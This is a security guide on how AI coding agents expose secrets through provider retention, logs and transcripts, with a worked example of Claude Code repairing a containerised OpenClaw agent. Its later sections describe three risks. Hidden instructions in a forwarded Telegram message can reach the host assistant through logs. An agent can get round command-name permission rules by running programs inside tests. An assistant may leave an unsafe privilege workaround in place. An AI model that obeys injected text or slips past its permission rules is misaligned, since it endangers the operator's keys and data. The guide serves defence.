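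### Exceptions to zero retention

Under zero data retention, Anthropic processes a request and does not store the prompt or the answer afterwards. Free, Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers cannot get it. Organisations can request it for Claude Code used with commercial API keys, and qualified Enterprise accounts can get a separate version. Anthropic warns that it does not cover developers who sign in to Claude Code at work with a personal account. Companies can prevent this by restricting the login to their own organisation.

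Several features are excluded because they need storage. Files uploaded through the Files API stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days. Recent versions of the web search and web fetch tools are also excluded by default because they run code to filter their results, although developers can turn that off.

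An operator can use one of these features by accident. Anthropic tells API customers with zero retention not to rely on the API to block excluded features, because a request may succeed and leave a stored copy. On Enterprise accounts, however, Anthropic's servers disable Claude Code features that would need to store prompts or answers.

Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its Fable and Mythos models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An organisation without the required retention gets an error if it tries to use Fable 5, so its conversations will not be stored without its knowledge. It can allow 30-day retention in a single workspace and keep zero retention elsewhere. Under a newer arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible organisations can have the data held for safety purposes sent to their own storage. This reduces what Anthropic holds, but the customer then has to protect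 that data.

If Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage policy, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years, even under zero retention. This matters most to security researchers, because their legitimate work can resemble an attack and their sessions are likely to contain credentials.

Legal holds are another exception to the normal deletion schedule. They require a company to preserve records that may matter in a lawsuit or an investigation. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because it had stored nothing of theirs. A court can therefore extend a company's normal 30-day retention period even if the operator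 has done nothing to cause it.

### Four promises that people confuse

Companies that run models often promise to encrypt customers' data, or not to train on it, keep it, or let staff read it. Any one of these promises can hold without the others. For example, when Claude Code users share a transcript after a rating request, Anthropic promises not to train on it, but the transcript is shared so that Anthropic can look at the session, and the company may keep it for six months.

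The promises also differ in the trouble they prevent:

| Promise | Break-in at the company | Court order | Dishonest employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No protection for stored copies | No protection | No protection |
| No retention | Little to steal afterwards | Little to hand over, unless a court orders the company to start keeping data | Little to read afterwards |
| No human review | No protection | No protection | Depends on whether software enforces the rule |
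| Encryption of stored data | Protects a stolen disk, but not data opened with a valid key | No protection if the company can decrypt | No protection from staff who can decrypt |

**No training** addresses the risk that a model might absorb the operator's text and reproduce it for someone else. It does not directly affect stored copies, but it can affect them indirectly, as with Anthropic's consumer accounts, where refusing training shortens the retention period. Cursor's Privacy Mode worked in a similar way for the people who used it.

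**No retention** protects best against all three, because there is no record to steal, demand or browse. An attacker inside the provider's systems, or an employee with access to live traffic, could still read the text while the request is being processed. The exceptions described above also apply, and the promise does not bind a tool supplier to whom the agent sends the same text.

A **no human review** policy mainly governs what authorised staff may do. It is useful because an operator may not want even an honest stranger reading private messages. How well it protects against a dishonest employee depends on access controls and logs that outsiders can seldom inspect.

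**Encryption** is the promise people are most likely to overrate. Encryption in transit ends at the server, as with the relays described earlier, and encryption at rest protects stored data from someone who takes the disk. Anthropic uses both. But storage services decrypt files for any program with a valid key. The attacker in Cursor's case had one, so even if the bucket was encrypted, the service would have decrypted the traces for them just as it did for Fireworks.

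Some cloud services, including Amazon's and Google's for Claude, let customers manage their own encryption keys. A customer can then make stored data unreadable by withdrawing the key, which helps after a breach at the provider if the customer hears about it in time.

### When to replace a key that reached a provider

The strongest reason to replace a disclosed key is that the operator can no longer control how many copies exist or how long they last. Even if every company in the chain deletes the conversation, someone who stole the key earlier can still use it until the service that issued it revokes it. If a developer revoked a key in the same month it entered a Cursor trace in 2025, a thief could not use it in October 2026.

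Waiting for a breach notice can leave leaked keys open to abuse. Wiz followed two organisations whose keys leaked through one of the developer platforms attacked that autumn. According to Infobae, somebody tested the keys of several organisations within 30 minutes of getting them. One key was used for about 800,000 calls over 30 hours, starting on the fourth day. The other appeared on the seventh day in what looked like a resale operation and was used for 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. At list prices, the two thefts cost more than $100,000.

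Those gaps may be too short for a warning to reach the operator in time. Notion heard from Fireworks on 2 November, nine days after the attackers reached the development machines, and a warning that slow would have come too late in both of Wiz's cases. Attackers also don't always wait before using what they steal. On 16 October attackers broke into OpenCode Console, which holds its users' keys for several model providers, and OpenCode notified the affected users the next day. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) quotes Seemant Sehgal of the security company BreachLock as saying that some users' charges had reached four figures before OpenCode disclosed the breach.

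Limits on a key reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. The second key in Wiz's study had restrictions, and more than a million calls still succeeded. Sehgal recommends a separate key for each project and a spending cap set at the model provider. The cap at least limits the worst-case bill for that kind of key, but it doesn't help when the stolen credential is a password for a customer database.

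Operators should decide which keys to replace by what each key can do, because replacing every key after every session would be exhausting and people would soon stop. They should promptly replace any disclosed credential that can publish software, administer a cloud account, read other people's data or spend large sums. A single theft of such a credential could do so much damage that the retention period hardly matters. Cursor's publishing credential belonged in this group.

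For less powerful keys, the length of storage can reasonably affect how soon the operator replaces them. Suppose a key can only call one paid service, with a cap of $20 a month. The operator could leave it until the next scheduled replacement if it went to a commercial account with 30-day retention. But if it went to a consumer account with training allowed, a copy may exist for five years, so it makes sense to replace the key right away, which takes only a few minutes.

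The risk is low enough to do nothing in a few cases:

- the key is a dummy, or the operator has already revoked it;
- it expires within minutes or hours, and nobody can use it to obtain a new one;
- it opens only a test database that contains invented data and accepts no connections from outside the laptop.

The last case needs checking because developers often reuse test passwords elsewhere. Zero retention is a reason to worry less about a key that grants little access, but it is not enough by itself for a powerful key. To rely on it, the operator would have to be sure that the session used no excluded feature, that nobody flagged the session, and that no other company received the text.

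Replacing a key helps only after the operator has stopped the agent from reading it, for example by moving it out of the project folder. The operator then creates a new key, switches their programs to it and revokes the old one at the service that issued it. Creating a new key often leaves the old one working, so trying the old key once after revoking it is a useful check that the service rejects it. The service's usage log may also show whether a stranger used the old key before it was revoked.

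Some secrets cannot be replaced once stolen. Uber's drivers cannot change their dates of birth, and the operator of the example laptop cannot revoke ten years of private messages. The only way to fully protect such data is to keep the agent from opening the file in the first place.

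## A host assistant that manages a containerised agent: a worked example

Keeping an agent away from secret files is harder when its job is to repair another agent, because it needs to read the settings, logs and transcripts where secrets collect. The following setup is hypothetical, but its parts behave as their documentation describes, and someone could build it in an afternoon.

### The setup

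The example laptop runs Linux with the ordinary Docker Engine. The operator wants a chat assistant for a Telegram group where friends discuss a software project. The operator asks Claude Code, the host assistant, to install OpenClaw in Docker and to fix it when it breaks. Claude Code sends its requests to Anthropic (company A), and OpenClaw uses models from another company (company B).

- Claude Code runs under the operator's everyday account, which can control Docker. Its built-in sandbox is off, as it is by default.
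- OpenClaw's whole gateway runs in the container, with tool sandboxing off, also the default.
- The container mounts OpenClaw's own folders and the project folder. The operator has deleted the project's `.env` file, but the Git history still contains it.
- Company B's model key and the Telegram bot token are in another `.env` file, next to the Compose file (the text file that describes the container to Docker). Docker Compose passes both to the container as environment variables.
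- The container can contact company B, Telegram and npm. The host assistant can contact any address.

### Writing the configuration

OpenClaw's installation guide, *Docker*, provides a setup script that prompts for the model keys, writes a new gateway token to `.env` and starts the container. The guide's command for connecting Telegram has the bot token typed into it.

An operator who asks an assistant to do the installation may well paste the keys into the chat. Company A then receives them in the operator's message, and they appear again in the commands the model outputs. Copies remain on company A's servers, in Claude Code's transcript and in the files the commands write. Operators can also paste secrets by accident along with copied set-up instructions, as Alderson describes in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*. Claude Code objected when Alderson pasted a secret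 but not when it read one itself.

The operator in this example is more careful. The assistant writes `TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN: ${TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN}` in the Compose file, and the operator types the real token into `.env` with their own editor. The model needs only the variable's name, so company A has received no key so far. If the operator had run the guide's Telegram command in a separate terminal, company A would still not have received the token, but the shell history would have kept it.

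OpenClaw's setup also creates a folder for the key that encrypts stored sign-in tokens, and the guide advises keeping that folder apart from the configuration folder. This helps if a backup of the configuration leaks, but it does not protect the tokens from the agent, because Compose mounts both folders in the same container.

### Displaying the container's settings

The bot does not answer in the group, so the operator asks the assistant to find out why. It starts by checking whether the container received the right settings. Docker has several commands for this, and most have a narrower form that reveals less:

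| Command | What it prints | Narrower form |
|---|---|---|
| `docker compose config` | The complete configuration, with variables filled in | `--no-interpolate` together with `--no-env-resolution`, or `--quiet` to check only that the file is valid |
| `docker compose config --environment` | The variables that Compose uses to fill in the file | `--services` or `--images`, which print only names |
| `docker inspect` | Docker's full record of the container | `--format` with a single field, such as the image name or the port numbers |
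| `docker logs` | Whatever the program wrote to its normal and error output | A filter that the operator supplies |

The assistant could have read the Compose file without seeing the Telegram token, because the file contains only a placeholder. `docker compose config` prints the same line with the token filled in. Docker's *Trust model for Compose files* recommends this command for reviewing an unfamiliar configuration, because a Compose file can import others that the reader would not otherwise see. The advice is sound for someone reading the output in a terminal, but when an assistant runs the command, company A also receives the values.

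According to Docker, `--no-interpolate` leaves placeholders as they are, and `--no-env-resolution` keeps Compose from loading the separate files that supply a container's variables. The operator needs both options because a key can come from either a placeholder or one of those files. Neither option hides a key typed directly into the Compose file. During a repair, the assistant can use `--hash` to check, without printing a container's configuration, whether it has changed.

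`docker inspect` discloses the same values. An old manual page on Debian's site shows sample output with an `Env` list of variable names and values. *Docker Secrets Management* (Khan, 2026) warns that anyone with access to the Docker socket can read variables this way. Limiting the output to the `Config` section, as one of Docker's examples does, is no safer because that section contains the variables. The command also works on stopped containers, so stopping the agent does not hide its keys.

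In this example, the assistant runs `docker inspect` without `--format`, so the full output goes to company A, including company B's model key and the Telegram token. Both are also saved in Claude Code's transcript on the laptop. Every further repair step in the session sends them to company A again.

The assistant could have started with a less revealing check. OpenClaw's gateway has two addresses, `/healthz` and `/readyz`, that report whether it is running and ready, and neither requires a token.

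### Environment variables and secret files

Docker advises against using environment variables for passwords and API keys, because many processes can often read them and debugging output may include them. With Compose, the operator can instead save the key in a file on the host, which Docker mounts under `/run/secrets/` in the containers that the Compose file lists. The program has to read the key from there. Some images accept an environment variable whose name ends in `_FILE` and whose value is the file's path.

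| Possible route to the key | Environment variable | Secret file |
|---|---|---|
| Full `docker inspect` output | Shows the key | Shows where the file is mounted |
| Crash report that lists the environment | Shows the key | Shows the path at most |
| Another command in the same container | Can read the key | Can read it if the file permissions allow |
| Program under the operator's account | Can read `.env` | Can read the original file on the host |
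| Anyone who controls Docker | Can read the key | Can read it by running a command in the container |

Secret files therefore prevent accidental printing much better than deliberate reading. Some accidental printing may still be possible, because Docker's trust model lists secrets loaded from files among the settings whose contents can appear in `docker compose config` output before any container starts. An operator can use a dummy secret to check whether this happens on their own version.

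The Compose secret on the example laptop is an ordinary file that Docker mounts. Spacelift and some other sources say Docker encrypts secrets at rest, but this applies to Swarm, Docker's system for running containers across several machines.

### Reading the logs

The settings look correct, so the assistant runs `docker logs`. According to Docker's *View container logs*, the content of the logs depends almost entirely on the program in the container. An agent's logs can include error messages, names of group members, and pieces of messages or web pages that the agent was processing when something failed.

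Keys can also end up in the agent's logs. Alderson lists several ways secrets can get there: a crash report includes environment variables, the agent reads those variables to diagnose a problem, or someone turns on detailed tracing. An assistant trying to fix a fault has good reason to read the variables or turn on tracing. OpenClaw redacts its logs, but one of the bugs described earlier could still put the Telegram token in an error message.

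The text exists in several places before the assistant reads it. OpenClaw writes rolling log files under `/tmp/openclaw/`. Docker also saves every line, with its time and source, in a separate file for each container, as described in *JSON File logging driver*. Once the assistant displays the log, there are also copies at company A and in Claude Code's transcript. Removing the container deletes Docker's file but not these two later copies.

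Some programs write only to their own log files, so `docker logs` shows little. The assistant would then look through the container's folders for the log, and may open other files too.

### Opening the transcripts

The log shows that Telegram messages arrive but that the agent stops halfway through its answers. To find out why, the assistant opens the agent's transcripts in the mounted configuration folder. OpenClaw's transcripts contain the conversation, tool calls and summaries that the gateway uses to rebuild the model's context.

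These are probably the most revealing files in the setup. They hold everything the agent has read from the project, along with messages from people who have never used Claude Code. The `media` folder may also contain photographs and documents. The friends in the group might expect Telegram and company B to receive what they write, but nobody has told them about company A.

The two companies may also keep the messages for different periods. If company B stores nothing and the operator's consumer Claude plan allows training, company A may spend five years storing a friend's message that it received only because the operator needed help with a bug.

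The database also holds model logins, which the assistant can disclose if it runs a command that prints the whole database. Querying only the last few messages in one session avoids this. An older installation may also have separate session files that remain as archives after an upgrade.

### Restarting the container

The assistant corrects a setting and restarts the container with `docker compose up -d`. The output normally lists only container names and their status, so this command discloses less than any of the others.

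Running the setup script again is riskier. The script rewrites `.env` from the variables in the current shell, so the guide tells users to load the old `.env` into the shell first. If the operator then starts Claude Code from that terminal, Claude Code inherits the Telegram token, and any command it runs that lists the environment sends the token to company A. Closing the terminal after the setup prevents this.

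Restarting the agent does not remove the transcripts, the keys or any instruction that a stranger's message got it to save, because these are stored in the mounted folders.

The repair can also weaken the container. On some Docker Desktop machines, OpenClaw's command-line container cannot look up network names after the Compose file removes certain privileges. The guide includes a workaround that restores them for a single command, with a warning against routine use. An assistant told to "make it work" may leave the workaround in place, so the operator should compare the Compose files from before and after the repair.

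### Data goes up, and instructions go with it

Docker prevents the containerised agent from seeing processes on the host or opening host files that nobody mounted. The host assistant can still look into the container through Docker and the mounted folders.

The contents of the container can therefore reach a company that the containerised agent never contacts. The container's egress allowlist does not prevent this, because the logs leave through the host assistant's connection. Company B's terms do not bind company A. Even an operator who compared privacy policies before choosing company B may expose the group's messages to company A at the first repair.

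Text from strangers reaches the host assistant the same way. Suppose a friend forwards a message that contains hidden instructions for AI agents, and OpenClaw ignores them but records the message. The next day, the host assistant reads it in the log or the transcript. If OpenClaw had followed the instructions, it could have reached the project and its own keys from inside the container. The host assistant can also reach the operator's SSH keys and start new containers.

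The containerised agent's resistance to prompt injection thus does little to protect the host assistant, which has to resist the same text itself, with more at stake. A false instruction may also look normal during a repair session, because genuine error messages often recommend a command to run. The tests described earlier found that current models resist most injected text, but the operator can avoid relying on this resistance by limiting what the assistant reads.

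### Who can read each secret

The following table applies the method to the finished job. "Default" means the observer can read the secret with its existing access, or receives it when the job runs as described. "If asked" means an agent would first have to open or send the secret, whether the operator, the model or a stranger's text caused this. "Out" means the observer cannot reach the secret without a software bug, a new mount, or the host assistant copying the secret into the container.

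Other host software means programs under the operator's everyday account. The approved services are Telegram and npm.

| Secret | Containerised agent | Host assistant | Company A | Company B | Other host software | Approved services | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code login | Out | Default | Default | Out | Default | If asked | It is in a plaintext file outside the mounts |
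| Company B's model key | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default | If asked | The assistant printed the full settings |
| Telegram token | Default | Default | Default | If asked | Default | Default | As above, and Telegram issued the token |
| SSH keys | Out | Default | If asked | Out | Default | If asked | Nobody mounted `~/.ssh` |
| Cloud credentials | Out | Default | If asked | Out | Default | If asked | They are only in `~/.aws`, which nobody mounted |
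| Browser cookies | Out | Default | If asked | Out | Default | If asked | The operator's login has unlocked the keyring |
| Source code | Default | Default | If asked | Default | Default | If asked | OpenClaw works on the code, but the repair did not need it |
| Git history | Default | Default | If asked | If asked | Default | If asked | The project mount includes `.git` |
| OpenClaw transcripts | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default | If asked | The assistant opened them for the repair |
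| Other people's messages | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default | Telegram carries them and OpenClaw stores them |

Of the 60 cells, 37 are "default", 15 are "if asked" and 8 are "out". All eight "out" cells are in the columns for the containerised agent and company B. The container protects four secrets from both: the Claude Code login, SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser cookies. Company A has no "out" cells. It receives five of the ten secrets during an ordinary repair and could receive the other five if the assistant opened the wrong file.

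Some of these assumptions are easy to break. OpenClaw's guide also explains how to run Claude Code inside the container as OpenClaw's model backend, with its settings and login in a persistent folder. An operator who mounts the host's `~/.claude` there to avoid a second login would give the containerised agent the host assistant's login. If the host assistant's transcripts are in the same folder, the agent could also read any secrets printed in them.

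On a Mac, the Keychain would improve two cells, those for the host assistant's and other host software's access to browser cookies.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each row below starts again from the original setup and changes one thing:

| Change | Default | If asked | Out | Cells improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 15 | 8 | |
| Secrets as files | 35 | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Filtered logs only | 37 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
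| Filtered logs, settings and transcripts | 33 | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Separate account for the host assistant, with rootless Docker | 29 | 9 | 22 | 14 |
| VM around the containerised agent only | 37 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| VM around both agents | 34 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Local model for the containerised agent | 29 | 12 | 19 | 11 |
| Local model for the host assistant | 30 | 9 | 21 | 13 |
| Temporary keys, replaced after setup | 35 | 17 | 8 | 2 |

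The counts show how widely a change works, but the cells are not equally important. Protecting one SSH key that opens a company's servers may matter more than protecting ten other cells.

**Storing secrets as files** stops company A from receiving company B's key and the Telegram token through `docker inspect`, so both cells change from "default" to "if asked". This assumes that the dummy test of `docker compose config` showed no leak. The containerised agent's access doesn't change, because its commands run beside the gateway and can presumably read the same files. The host assistant and other host software can still read the original files.

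**Filtered logs.** Filtering only the logs changes no cell in the table, because company A still receives the keys through the settings and the messages through the transcripts. The operator has to filter the logs, settings and transcripts. A short script could print only the time, severity and recognised error code from each log line, and only the image name and port numbers from the settings. Company A's cells for both of OpenClaw's keys, its transcripts and other people's messages then become "if asked".

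A filter that keeps only known fields is better than one that removes known secrets, because it also drops ordinary passwords and strangers' instructions. However, the assistant will sometimes lack the detail it needs, and the operator will then have to read the original log and describe the problem.

The filter works only if the assistant uses it. Denying `docker logs` and `docker inspect` through permission rules should be enough for ordinary repairs, but an agent can often get around a rule about command names. Alderson points out that an agent with permission to edit and run tests can run any program by putting it in a test.

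**A separate user account.** The host assistant gets its own account and runs OpenClaw from there, sharing only the project folder with the operator. The assistant can no longer reach the SSH keys, cloud credentials or browser cookies, so neither can company A or the approved services. That closes nine cells. Five more close because programs running under the operator's everyday account can no longer read the Claude Code login, OpenClaw's two keys, its transcripts or other people's messages.

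The nine cells depend on rootless Docker. If the assistant's account controlled the ordinary Docker daemon, the assistant could still reach the operator's home folder, and the operator would keep only the other five cells despite having created the account.

File permissions also need checking. GitLab's *GHSA-vr7j-g7jv-h5mp* (2026) records that affected OpenClaw versions created transcript files that other users of the same computer could read, so the separate account might not have kept those transcripts private. OpenClaw also recommends full-disk encryption, which protects the data on a stolen laptop but doesn't change any cell here, because the disk is unlocked while the agents run.

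Putting only the containerised agent in a VM doesn't change the table, because the mounts, keys and host assistant stay the same. It does make kernel bugs less likely to change the eight "out" cells, though.

Running both agents inside a VM closes the same nine cells as the separate account. The host assistant can control Docker inside the VM but cannot mount the operator's files. Alderson recommends throwaway VMs for agents that need Docker and reports that resuming one from a saved snapshot takes seconds. Anthropic lists Docker Sandboxes, a microVM with its own Docker daemon, as a way to run Claude Code. This count is based on the assumption that the operator's account owns the VM's disk file and can open it, so other host software keeps its access.

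A VM also does not limit what the agents do with services they can reach. In Alderson's example, somebody has accidentally given the agent administrator access to a test database. The agent could use that access to run programs on the database server, which may have a network connection that the VM lacks.

If the containerised agent uses a model on the laptop, company B is no longer involved and its key no longer exists, which closes eleven cells. Telegram still carries the group's messages, as OpenClaw points out, and company A still receives them at the next repair. An operator who chose a local model for privacy could easily overestimate how much privacy it provides.

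The model server needs protection. In OpenClaw's guide, the Ollama server listens on `0.0.0.0`, meaning all of the laptop's network addresses, so that the container can reach it. Other computers on the same Wi-Fi network may also be able to use it unless a firewall blocks them.

Running the host assistant on a local model closes thirteen cells, and company A receives none of the repair data. A model small enough for a laptop will probably be worse at the repair, and it may be easier to mislead with text in a log. Claude Code's hostname check would still contact Anthropic by default.

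The operator uses **temporary keys**, either short-lived or freshly issued, during the installation. When everything works, they close the assistant's session, put new keys in `.env` themselves and revoke the old ones. The count is the same as for secret files, but replacing the keys also makes any copies in the chat, the shell history and company A's records useless, whichever step put them there. This protection lasts only until the assistant next prints the settings, so it combines well with secret files. It has no effect on transcripts or messages.

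If a proxy exists for a service, it would protect OpenClaw's keys more permanently by holding the real keys outside the container, as the brokers described earlier do.

A VM around both agents with all three filters is probably the best combination for someone who lets a host assistant repair an agent that strangers can influence. It leaves 30 cells at "default", 13 at "if asked" and 17 at "out", and the only secret company A then receives by default is its own login. The separate account with the same filters leaves fewer cells at "default" (25), but it depends on correct file permissions and does not add a second kernel.

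Even with these changes, the containerised agent, the host assistant and Telegram can still read other people's messages, so those three cells in the last row of the table stay the same. The operator can at least avoid using those messages for repairs by reproducing the fault in a separate test chat with an invented message and showing the assistant only that session.
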